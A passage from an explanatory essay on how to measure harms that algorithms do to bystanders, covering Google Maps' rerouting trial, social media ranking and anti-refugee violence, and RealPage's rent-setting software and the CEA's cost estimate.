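
All figures except the number of drivers are in minutes. An operator who ran the test with 100 drivers and again with 500 would see the saving fall from 18 minutes to 10, and could guess that it would keep falling as more drivers joined. Running a test at two sizes takes little extra work and can detect this problem.

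Statisticians use the term interference when treating one person in an experiment changes the outcome for others. Li, Johari and Kuang (2023), in *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion*, give the example of an emergency department, where a surge of patients lengthens the wait for whoever arrives next. A trial that changes how many patients come will therefore affect people in both the treatment and control groups.

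In the two-road example, the drivers on the shortcut delay only one another. In reality, their leaving the highway would also speed up the control group. The test compares the shortcut's users with everybody else, so this benefit would make the shortcut look worse.

The operator can't see the last column of the table, because residents belong to neither group. Asking the app's users about noise at home wouldn't help either. Random assignment puts about a tenth of the users who live on the side street in the treated group and the rest in the control group. Both groups hear the same cars, so the difference in noise between them is zero however loud the street becomes.

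### Switching whole areas

In cluster randomisation, the experimenter randomly selects whole areas and gives every user in them the new version. Drivers who delay each other are then mostly in the same group, and the experimenter can count crashes or measure noise across the whole area, so the results include effects on people who don't use the app.

The method needs many areas with little traffic between them. If the areas are neighbourhoods, cars pushed out of one may end up in a control area next door, which makes the treated area look better than it should. Cities are better separated, but there are few of them and they differ a lot. Suppose average speeds vary between cities with a standard deviation of 10% (an invented figure). The gap between the averages of five treated and five untreated cities would then have a standard deviation of about 6% through chance alone, which would hide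 an effect of 2%. Each area also has to contain the people affected, who in the case of a chatbot may include a user's sister in another country.

A switchback experiment turns the change on and off for one whole area in alternating periods, which avoids comparing different cities. Li and colleagues explain that this helps to account for interference, because everyone in the area gets the same version at any one time. If someone measures conditions for bystanders, the experimenter can also compare them between "on" and "off" periods.

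*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) compared switchbacks with event studies, which make a change once and compare before with after. The researchers used data from two similar computer-network links, including a period when both links received the same treatment, so any reported effect was false. The event studies gave false alarms on most measures, while none of the switchback schedules did. The researchers reconstructed both designs from existing data, so a live trial might have given slightly different results.

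Switchbacks give the wrong answer when the effect of an "on" day lasts into the next "off" day. If 100 drivers take the side street on "on" days and 30 of them like it enough to return on "off" days, a counter shows a difference of 70 cars, although the app is responsible for 100. Slow effects are even harder to measure this way, because they don't start and stop as the app is switched on and off. More people may start driving over several months because the highway is faster, and a family may eventually move away from a noisy street.

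### Measuring without the operator's help

Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, a change that reaches some places earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome they study. *Navigating Change*, by Jerch, La Nauze and Peng, uses the gradual addition of live bus and train tracking to Google Maps across 128 transit systems. Three years after a system got the feature, its ridership per head was 14% higher, and survey data showed commuters switching from cars. Fewer cars would benefit people beside the road. The 14% estimate would be too high if the systems that got tracking early were also improving their services in other ways.

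Fremont, California, had a smaller opportunity to measure an app's effect. KALW (2017) reports that the city told Waze about a new traffic sign, and Waze soon stopped sending drivers that way, but Google Maps took more than three months to recognise the sign. The city could have counted cars before and after Google updated its map. Because the sign stayed the same, a sudden drop at the update would probably have been Google's share of the traffic. Street closures like those in Leonia also allow a before-and-after comparison, but they stop locals who take shortcuts as well as the app's users.

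Traffic counters, noise meters and crash records cover everyone, whichever app they use. Somebody has to install the counters and meters before the change, preferably not only on streets where people have already complained. The main weakness of all three sources is that they don't record why a driver came.

An operator that runs a switchback experiment could let the city measure the effect on traffic by giving it the dates, without sharing any trip data. Suppose a street gets about 1,000 cars a day, with a standard deviation of 100. After six months of alternating days with the system on and off, the difference between the "on" and "off" averages would have a standard error of about 15 cars a day, so the city would usually detect a rise of a little over 40 cars a day.

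Researchers have to ask residents whether they sleep worse or keep their children indoors, because traffic counters don't measure either. The survey sample should be drawn from addresses, because a sample of app accounts would miss people who don't use the app. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) lists residents, parents, truck drivers and local authorities among the groups whose interests can conflict with those of a navigation app's users. Angry residents are more likely to reply than indifferent ones, and they may blame an app for traffic it didn't send. One remedy is to ask about the previous day's traffic on randomly chosen days, without telling residents whether the change was in effect.

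### Google's rerouting trial

In 2026 the journal *Nature Cities* published a switchback trial that Google had run on real roads in ten large US cities over six months. Google's own account, *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), describes it as the first large-scale study of using navigation platforms to improve traffic. In each city the researchers chose roughly 100 road segments with recurring jams or heavy demand at peak hours.

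On treatment days, Google Maps added a hidden penalty to those segments when it ranked routes. With a 2-minute penalty (an invented figure), a 21-minute alternative would rank above a 20-minute route through a jam. The penalty is similar to the toll in the two-road example, except that nobody pays it. On control days the app ranked routes as usual.

The trial alternated daily between treatment and no treatment. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation over six months would give each city about 13 treated and 13 untreated Mondays, and the same split for each of the other days of the week.

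The changed ranking applied to all trips that would have included a chosen segment, but fewer than 2% of observed trips got a different route. unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026) reports that the average detour was about 30 seconds and that the app moved some drivers in San Francisco from Highway 101 to Interstate 280. This fits Google's rule that alternatives should have similar travel times and use similar types of road. The rule probably kept most of the diverted cars off residential streets.

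Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and Google estimated that fuel consumption there fell by 0.5 to 1.0%. Across all affected segments, including those that gained traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% during the morning and afternoon peaks. Los Angeles had the largest improvement on targeted roads, at about 4.6%.

### How the statistical model works

Google's researchers analysed the data with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates effects for cities and for hours of the day together. With only about 90 days of each kind, a single city's result is noisy, so the model lets each city borrow information from the others. In the simplest version of such a model, the estimate for one city is

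w × (the city's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average over all cities), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the amount by which the true effect varies between cities and σ is the standard error of the city's own result. Suppose the average is 2%, τ is 1 point, and one city shows a gain of 5%. If its standard error is 2 points, w is 0.2 and the model brings the estimate down to 2.6%. With a standard error of half a point, w is 0.8 and the estimate stays at 4.4%. (These numbers are invented.)

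For each effect, the model gives a range of possible values with a probability for each, and Google reported the medians. Borrowing information across cities makes it less likely that one city will show a large benefit by chance. It also pulls the estimate for a city where the trial did harm towards the average, unless the data from that city are precise.

The average for all affected segments can also hide a bad result on a particular road. If 99 segments speed up by 0.5% and one slows by 10%, the average still rises by 0.4%.

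### What the trial left out

Arora and Kreidieh write that navigation users and non-users share the benefits. This is plausible for other drivers, since a car without the app moves at the same speed as the traffic around it. Their account measures speed, travel time, fuel and emissions. It gives no results for noise or crashes, or for pedestrians, cyclists or residents, and faster traffic may not be an improvement for someone trying to cross a road.

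Residents near the roads that gained traffic are the most likely to be harmed. In Atlanta, the trial moved cars from a central highway onto a larger number of road segments, mostly around the edge of the region, with a smaller increase on each. Google reports that average speeds on these outer roads remained higher even with the extra cars.

Small increases in traffic can still matter for noise, because sound levels depend on the logarithm of the number of cars. At the same speed, another 100 cars an hour add 3 decibels on a street that had 100, but only about 0.04 on a highway that had 10,000. A count of cars on each street would therefore be more useful to residents than a citywide average.

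The drivers' gain is also small enough for such omissions to affect the verdict. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, reports from the paper that the average saving was 0.25% of a trip, and that ordinary variation from day to day is 40 times as large. (The 0.7% cut in travel times that several outlets report may refer to a different set of trips.)

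If the 0.25% applies to all trips and the average trip takes 30 minutes, drivers save 75 minutes per 1,000 trips. The app rerouted at most 20 of those trips. If ten of the rerouted cars each caused 8 minutes of harm on a street like the one in the two-road example, residents would lose 80 minutes, more than drivers saved. Google's rule about similar roads makes a share that high unlikely, but published counts by road type would show the actual share.

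Google projects that the change could save thousands of tons of CO₂-equivalent per city per year, but iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* points out that the trial did not measure this saving. Freer roads might also attract new drivers, which would reduce the saving. According to unwire.hk, Alexandre Bayen, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the team kept its changes marginal partly to avoid this. The trial was unlikely to detect new drivers because it returned to normal every other day.

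Google chose the roads, ran the trial, supplied the data and employed many of the researchers. RedState says that every author works or has worked for Google Research, and that the company released its statistical code but not its trip data. The journal's referees could therefore assess the method, but without the trip data outsiders can't repeat the analysis or look up a particular street.

iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* reports that Google also declined to tell the news site SFGate whether local authorities had known about the trial. A city that had known the dates could have checked the results with its own traffic counters. The trial is good evidence that a small detour for a few drivers can slightly speed up traffic for many others, but it provides very little evidence about effects on people outside cars.

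### Main roads or side streets

Researchers can simulate the same morning with and without a navigation app and record what happens on every street. They don't always use this to measure the effects on drivers who don't use the app. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, reported 6.5% shorter travel times and 1.7% lower CO₂ emissions, but only for vehicles that followed the app's routes. These figures would not include any delay to other cars.

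In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and repeated each step ten times with different drivers. Routes for drivers using a service came from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. Other drivers took the simulator's fastest route with some random error.

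When all drivers used a navigation service, they used fewer different road segments than when none did, by about 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome. In heavy traffic, emissions fell at first as more drivers used a service, but in many cases the benefit shrank or disappeared at higher adoption. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps ended 9% above the level with no service. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22% even at full adoption. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), another simulation, found that traffic flowed best when 30 to 60% of drivers followed live routing.

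In the Italian simulations, traffic moved towards highways and other major roads rather than side streets. Major roads make up about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions rose from 18 to 36% in Florence, from 10 to 26% in Milan and from 26 to 34% in Rome. People who live beside major roads would be the most exposed.

In Contropiano's *Google Maps peggiora il traffico?* (2026), Luca Pappalardo, one of the researchers, says that these people tend to have lower incomes than residents of the centre, so navigation services may favour the better-off. He calls this hypothesis plausible but not demonstrated, because the simulations did not include incomes.

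Two features of Cornacchia and colleagues' method make it unlikely to detect apps sending drivers through side streets. First, they requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic instead of live jams, and the study couldn't include Waze. Yet residents complain mostly about drivers escaping a jam. Second, the simulated drivers without an app know the network fairly well, whereas real ones might stay on the main road because they don't know another way. If so, the simulation starts with too many cars on small streets and exaggerates how many the apps remove.

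By contrast, Cabannes (2022) concludes in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* that navigation apps spread congestion through the network. This fits the cut-through traffic in the studies that Toso and colleagues discuss. Both effects can occur in the same city. An app may keep most drivers on the main road on an ordinary morning but send hundreds past a school after a crash. An annual average would then show quieter side streets and hide the heavy traffic that residents experienced after the crash.

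### What is known about residential streets

Most direct evidence from side streets comes from complaints and short observations. In the mid-2010s, residents of Sherman Oaks in Los Angeles blamed Waze for queues on their hillside roads. One Monday at 7:30, a reporter for the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* saw more than two dozen cars backed up across the driveways of more than a dozen houses. Over 150 cars passed in less than an hour.

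These figures show that the street was busy, but not how busy it had been before Waze or how many of the drivers were using Waze. The city's transport department received hundreds of complaints a year and couldn't say how many concerned Waze. A spokeswoman added that traffic had grown everywhere with the population and the economy. Waze replied that it had seen no data showing unusually heavy use of any one residential street. Only Waze could check which cars had followed its directions, and it had an interest in the answer.

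Fremont's engineers gathered their own evidence by opening navigation apps at busy times and noting where the apps sent drivers. ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* describes Waze directing drivers off Interstate 680 and past a high school at about three o'clock, just as students were leaving. This shows that the app recommended the route, but not how many drivers followed it. To find that out, the engineers would also need a counter on the street, and could compare traffic when the app recommended the shortcut with traffic at similar times when it didn't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a jam on the highway both triggers the recommendation and leads drivers who already know the shortcut to take it.

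Studies of local streets can cover a whole metropolitan area. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) modelled 19 million trips in a day in the San Francisco Bay Area and examined how the effects of live rerouting varied by road type and region.

California has ordered a study of how navigation apps affect real streets. According to El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*, the governor signed AB 2015 on 14 September 2026, requiring the state transport department, Caltrans, to run a pilot study in one area and report by 1 January 2029. The study will cover traffic that apps move from state highways to local roads, pavement wear, crashes, and delays to police, fire and ambulance crews, but noise isn't listed.

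Counters alone can't separate the apps' traffic from other traffic, so Caltrans would have the same problem as Los Angeles. If the app companies agreed to switch shortcuts through the pilot area on for some dates and off for others, Caltrans could measure the difference itself.

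## Deciding whether the reward caused the harm: social media feeds

A social media feed usually harms outsiders through its users, who read something and then treat other people differently, whereas a navigation app harms residents directly by sending cars past their homes. Many other things affect how people treat each other, so it is hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm, and harder to show that its reward did.

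Most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, or how likely the user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. Critics of these feeds often treat three claims as one: that outsiders were harmed by the platform's existence, by the ranking of its posts, or by ranking them for engagement. If a user posts a false accusation about a neighbour who has no account, for example, the harm to the neighbour would have a different cause under each claim.

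| Situation | People who hear the accusation |
|---|---|
| No platform, only word of mouth | 20 |
| Feed with the newest posts first | 200 |
| Feed ranked by what users say they value | 100 |
| Feed ranked by predicted engagement | 2,000 |

The accusation reaches 2,000 people through the engagement feed. That is 1,980 more than if the platform did not exist, 1,800 more than through a feed without ranking, and 1,900 more than through a feed ranked for a different reward. Only the last comparison tests the choice of reward, and its result depends on which alternative reward the analyst picks. Measuring the harm also requires finding out what happened to the neighbour, but most experiments on feeds survey only users.

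### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017, including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. The victims were third parties because they could be harmed whether or not they used Facebook.

As a measure of hostility online, Müller and Schwarz counted how many posts each week mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, an anti-immigration party. As a measure of local exposure, they took the share of each municipality's residents who had been active on that page. If Facebook spreads hostility, a surge of posts should raise attacks most where many people use the page. In simplified form, their model is

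attacks per refugee = β × (local users × weekly posts) + municipality level + week level + controls + error

Giving each municipality its own level accounts for permanent differences, such as a stronger local far right, and giving each week its own level accounts for national events that affect every place equally. A municipality with one standard deviation more AfD page users had about 35% more attacks, relative to the average rate, in a week with many refugee posts (one standard deviation above average) than in a week with few (one standard deviation below). The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* repeated a figure of about 50% from an earlier draft.

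Places with many AfD page users could still differ in ways that the controls miss, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at internet and Facebook outages. Attacks were 70% below average during severe local internet outages and about 40% below average in weeks with one of eight major Facebook outages. During both kinds of outage, places with many AfD page users no longer had extra attacks in hostile weeks.

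The 70% figure is based on very few events. The data cover 4,466 municipalities for 111 weeks, but only 313 municipality-weeks had a severe internet outage. At the average rate, these would contain about two attacks. Müller and Schwarz tested whether the result could be due to chance by assigning the outages at random 500 times. The real interaction of outages with posts and page users was stronger than 97% of the random ones, and the figure for Facebook outages was 95%. Weeks with a Facebook outage would normally contain about 30 attacks each, but there were only eight outages, and anything else that happened in the same weeks could have affected the result. Facebook outages also tend to last hours, so a 40% drop over a whole week seems too large for the exposure they removed.

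Other checks support a link between Facebook and attacks on refugees. AfD posts about Jews, Muslims or the European Union did not predict the attacks, and the link between posts about refugees and attacks weakened when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship dominated the news. The party's local vote share made no significant difference once the model included AfD page users.

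An early draft measured general Facebook use by the number of local people active on the German fan page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) called this method suspect, following the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Schwarz replied that no figures on Facebook use by municipality existed (Tidey, *High Facebook usage linked to anti-refugee attacks in Germany*, 2018). The 2019 draft uses Nutella fans only as an alternative measure, which gives similar results. The study had not passed peer review in 2018, but an economics journal later published it as *Fanning the flames of hate* (2021).

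The study is fairly good evidence that access to Facebook increased attacks, but it doesn't test ranking. An outage removes posts, private messages, groups and ranking together, and a Facebook that showed the newest posts first might have had the same effect. Müller and Schwarz claim only that social media spread a hatred that had other sources. Their later study of the United States, *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), doesn't test ranking either. They found that counties with higher Twitter use had more anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. To separate Twitter's effect from local attitudes, they used differences in uptake that went back to a 2007 festival where Twitter gained early users.

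### What people lose when everyone else joins

A platform can also harm people who don't use it, by leaving them out of what their friends are doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, put a dollar value on this loss by surveying US college students in 2023. Their main samples had 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram.

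Users first made a series of choices between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks for money. The amount offered changed after each answer to narrow down the lowest payment they would accept. They then made the same choices assuming the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to deactivate too. Finally, they chose whether everyone's account, including their own, should stay active or be deactivated, and how much money they would give up to get that outcome. Non-users answered only a version of this last question. The researchers told students that a computer would draw the actual offer, so demanding more than their true minimum could only lose them a deal they wanted.

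| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user wants when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| What a non-user would pay for all users to quit | $65 | $39 |

The average TikTok user would therefore be $24 better off if nobody on campus had the app, but $55 worse off after quitting alone. So a user who quit alone would be $79 ($24 + $55) worse off than in a world without the app. Non-users put their own loss at $65. An ordinary valuation of TikTok would count only the $55, as a benefit.

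A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that users and non-users together would pay an average of $43 to remove TikTok from campus. Non-users make up almost half of that sample, partly because many users declined to join a study that might deactivate their account. About a third of the students who started the survey were non-users, and weighting the two groups to match that share lowers the average to about $38.

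The researchers had said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. They never did, so no campus went without TikTok. Instagram participants thought, on average, that the deactivation had a 45% chance of happening. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably valued the apps more. The Instagram figure for non-users comes from just 25 people.

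Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same survey about map and navigation apps to check whether students disliked phones or technology companies in general. Users of those apps wanted a substantial payment even when everybody would lose the app. The researchers didn't separately survey people who live on side streets.

These losses come from the platform's existence and popularity. The students' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which a feed that shows the newest posts first could also cause.

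### Feeds with and without ranking

Researchers can test the effect of ranking itself by giving some users a ranked feed and others the newest posts first. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a trial in which Twitter did this with about 2 million users. Ranking boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the trial found no such boost for extreme groups. It did not show that the extra exposure harmed anyone.

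Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, experimented with changes to users' feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts and showing less from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarisation. A more recent experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which switched people between chronological and ranked feeds, had mixed effects on political opinions and also left hostility towards the other party unchanged.

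These results are evidence against ranking having a large, quick effect on the average user's attitudes. They are much weaker evidence about effects on third parties, because a user whose own feed is chronological still talks to friends with ranked feeds and reads politicians who write for ranked feeds. This is the interference problem described in the previous section.

Average attitudes can also stay the same while a few people become violent. Even if a different person had committed each of the 759 assaults and arson attacks in the German data, a random sample of 9,000 residents would have about a 90% chance of including none of them. A survey of users would therefore almost certainly miss an effect on such people.

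### Engagement compared with other rewards

Chang asserts that if outrage increases attention, an engagement-ranked feed learns to show outrage. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

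The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility to the reader's political opponents. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents after reading the tweets. They did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had selected. Readers might misjudge a tweet's tone, but the language model GPT-4 labelled the content in broadly the same way.

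This comparison still tests ranking in general. To test engagement as the reward, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets, ordered by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, though it may also have favoured posts that agreed with the user's own views. This study comes closest in this section to isolating the reward, but the analysis was exploratory, nobody used the third feed in daily life, and the outcomes were users' feelings about a handful of tweets. In both this study and the experiments on language models trained to win likes, engagement favoured divisive content, but this study didn't cover disinformation.

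Later experiments changed real feeds. According to Stray and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarising posts down users' Twitter feeds for ten days. The gap between users' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension randomly gave each person the normal feeds or one of five altered versions:

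- posts that show qualities such as compassion or reasoning moved up
- the same, with insults and outrage also moved down
- political posts replaced by ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- political posts replaced by ones likely to interest both sides
- news from credible and varied sources added

Across all five versions, an index of hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth fell by 1.5 degrees. The fall in the gap is small, but it would undo roughly two and a half years of growth at the average rate of recent decades, about 0.6 degrees a year. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The changed feeds had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, or well-being.

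The polarisation result only just passes the usual 5% test, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of ten independent outcomes had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed. Piccardi's similar result makes luck a less likely explanation.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about whether the reward caused the harm. The extension reordered or added to the top 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected, so the platform's own ranking still affected what people saw. If adding news to a feed reduces hostility, that doesn't show that engagement ranking had increased it, since the news might have had the same effect on someone who never used social media. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made the change for everyone, because writers would then have a reason to post differently.

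All the ranking experiments described here measured users or the content they saw, and none measured what happened to people who were not using the feed. A platform could measure this by changing the reward for whole municipalities chosen at random and comparing their police records with those of the rest. At the German rate of about 30 incidents a week, there would be about 780 in six months. With half the municipalities in each group, the comparison would usually detect a fall in incidents of about a fifth. If the incidents clustered in a few places, it would detect only a larger fall.

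### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Anti-Rohingya posts had circulated for years on Facebook, which most people online in Myanmar relied on for news.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a determining role. In its written report, the mission was more careful about causation and called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

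Amnesty International went further in its 2022 report *The Social Atrocity*. It concluded that Meta had contributed substantially to the abuses, because algorithms built to maximise engagement had amplified hatred of the Rohingya. Its evidence included interviews with Rohingya refugees and internal documents that former Meta employee Frances Haugen had disclosed.

In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment that it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. This admission concerns moderation, which can be poor whatever reward the feed uses, so it does not show that the reward caused the harm.

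Nobody has shown how much of the violence would have happened with a different ranking. The army planned its campaign and had its own command structure. It also spread propaganda through covert Facebook pages with large followings, and those followers would have seen many of the posts in a chronological feed too. Facebook's best-known ranking change, which favoured posts that prompt comments and conversation, came in January 2018, so it can't explain attacks from the previous August.

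Meta could narrow the uncertainty if it still has the logs. For a sample of users in Myanmar in mid-2017, it could list the posts available to each user, re-rank them by date, and count how many fewer times people would have seen incitement. This would measure only exposure, so investigators would still need testimony or court records to connect the posts with people who took part in attacks or helped the army.

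### What courts have decided

Several lawsuits have raised these questions, but the main rulings concern whether a court can hear the claim. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for at least $150 billion. A federal judge dismissed the case because they had sued too late, without ruling on causation.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 church shooting in Charleston argued in court that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. In February 2025 a federal appeals court held that arranging users' posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claim. Another appeals court had considered the case of a ten-year-old TikTok user who died after seeing a dangerous challenge. It ruled in August 2024 that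 TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them.

Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear a case against Meta over the war in Ethiopia. One claimant's father, a chemistry professor, was murdered after Facebook posts named and threatened him. If the case reaches a full trial, the court may have to decide how much ranking contributed to a third party's death.

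### A checklist for attribution

An investigator can use the same five checks for a feed, a navigation app or a chatbot.

| Check | Question to answer | Finding that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible route | Which outputs reached whom, and what did those people then do to the outsider? | The people who did the harm never saw the outputs |
| Comparison without the reward | What would the same system have done with a different reward? | The harm is just as large |
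| Timing | Did the harm rise after the reward took effect and fall when it stopped? | The rise came first |
| Dose | Is there more harm where exposure is greater? | Heavily exposed places are no worse off |
| Rival explanations | What else could have produced the same pattern? | Another cause fits the dates and places equally well |

The comparison is the most important check for a claim that the reward caused the harm. A system can pass the other four checks when the harm comes from people misusing it, or from the system existing at all, and changing the reward might then achieve little. The operator usually holds the data needed, so an investigator should ask early for records of past ranking changes, the dates of A/B tests, and logs that would allow a replay with a different reward.

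An investigator who establishes that the reward caused harm still has to estimate how much. Suppose a good comparison shows 35% more attacks with the reward than without it. Of every 135 attacks, 100 would have happened anyway and the reward caused the other 35, or about 26%. Statistics alone can't identify which attacks those were. Some courts ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused a particular injury. There, every victim could lose if statistics were the only evidence, because each has only a 26% chance of being one of the extra cases.

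## Estimating the total cost: software that sets rents

Once an investigator has decided that a system caused harm, they can in principle calculate the total by multiplying the average harm per person by the number of people harmed. Published estimates of what rent-setting software costs American tenants differ by a factor of about three, even though this harm is already in dollars, and some economists think the true effect is very small.

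Most of the evidence concerns RealPage, a Texas software company. RealPage is the operator, the landlords who subscribe are its users, and their tenants are third parties.

### How the software recommends a rent

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, use RealPage's public documents to describe how its software recommends rents. The software forecasts supply and demand for a building and estimates the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%. It then recommends a rent for each type of flat and each length of lease. Managers can change or ignore the recommendation, but they reportedly accept it 80 to 90% of the time.

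The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. A later version of the complaint, summarised in the Federal Register (2025), added six landlords and alleged that they had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and to use the software to align their rents. According to the headings of the complaint on GovInfo, RealPage's YieldStar and its successor, AIRM, used competitors' nonpublic data, including data on future occupancy, while a third product, LRO, relied mainly on information that landlords entered about their competitors. According to the complaint, RealPage also pushed clients to switch on automatic acceptance.

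Software shared by competing landlords could raise rents if it maximises their combined revenue instead of each landlord's own. In an earlier version of their study, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that a typical building loses 4.79% of its tenants if it alone raises the rent by 1%, but only 1.93% if every apartment building in the market does the same. Most of the tenants lost by a building that acts alone would therefore move to a competitor. Software that counts the competitor's revenue as well as the landlord's would offset part of the landlord's loss with the competitor's gain, so it would recommend a higher rent. Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear whether RealPage's software maximises landlords' revenue separately or jointly.

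### From elasticity to $3.8 billion

In December 2024 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordinated pricing cost tenants in buildings with RealPage software an average of $70 a month, or 4% of their rent. The estimate exceeded $100 a month in six large metropolitan areas, and the estimated national total for 2023 was $3.8 billion.

The appendix by CEA (2024) gives the method. For each metropolitan area, it compares the mark-up (the rent minus the landlord's cost of letting one more flat) under coordination with the mark-up under independent pricing. The Council can't observe landlords' costs, so it works them out from a standard result in economics. A landlord who faces an elasticity of e, written here as a positive number, makes the most profit when

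cost = rent × (1 − 1/e)

If tenants leave easily, the elasticity e is large and the rent is close to cost. The elasticity for all buildings on the same software lies between 4.79 and 1.93, depending on the software's share of the area's apartments. The Council interpolates linearly between these two values.

In this example, the average rent in an area is $1,750, since the cost of $70 is 4% of rent, and one product covers 22% of apartments (an invented share).

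| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity for the whole group | 4.79 − 2.86 × 0.22 | 4.16 |
| Landlord's cost | $1,750 × (1 − 1/4.16) | $1,329 |
| Mark-up under coordination | $1,750 − $1,329 | $421 |
| Rent under independent pricing | $1,329 ÷ (1 − 1/4.79) | $1,680 |
| Mark-up under independent pricing | $1,680 − $1,329 | $351 |
| Cost of coordination | $421 − $351 | $70 |

The total cost depends heavily on the software's share. If the share is 11% instead of 22%, the cost falls to about $32 per home and half as many households pay it, so the total for the area falls by more than three quarters.

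A cost of $70 a month is $840 a year per home, so the national total of $3.8 billion corresponds to about 4.5 million homes. Calder-Wang and Kim calculate 4.2 million from RealPage's statement that its products cover 10.4% of rentals in metropolitan areas. The two counts are close, so any serious error in the total is more likely to come from the $70 estimate.

### What the Council assumed

The calculation assumes that landlords who use the software were already charging coordinated rents. If they were competing, $1,750 would be the competitive rent and the true cost of coordination would be zero, but the formula would still produce $70. It gives a positive cost wherever anyone uses the software, so it can't show that coordination took place. The Council relied on Calder-Wang and Kim for evidence of coordination. Their study also supplied both elasticities, so agreement between the two estimates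 would only weakly confirm either one.

The Council also acknowledged that it had only one average rent for each metropolitan area and that it held its elasticities constant as rents rose. It added that landlords might have coordinated without the software, in which case the software did not cause the cost.

The Council nevertheless called $3.8 billion a likely lower bound, because the total leaves out tenants whose landlords don't use the software. When RealPage's clients raise their rents, some renters turn to other buildings, whose landlords can then charge more too. The United States has about 22 million apartments in buildings with five or more homes, so roughly 17.5 million are outside the Council's 4.5 million. If their rents rose by just $10 a month (an invented figure), the total would grow by $2.1 billion a year. However, even with this omission, the total could still be too high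 if the Council's $70 overestimates the direct effect.

### A lower estimate from building records

Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination directly. They collected annual rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, and the dates when management companies adopted pricing software. Their data run from 2005 to 2019, and by the end of that period about a quarter of the buildings used the software.

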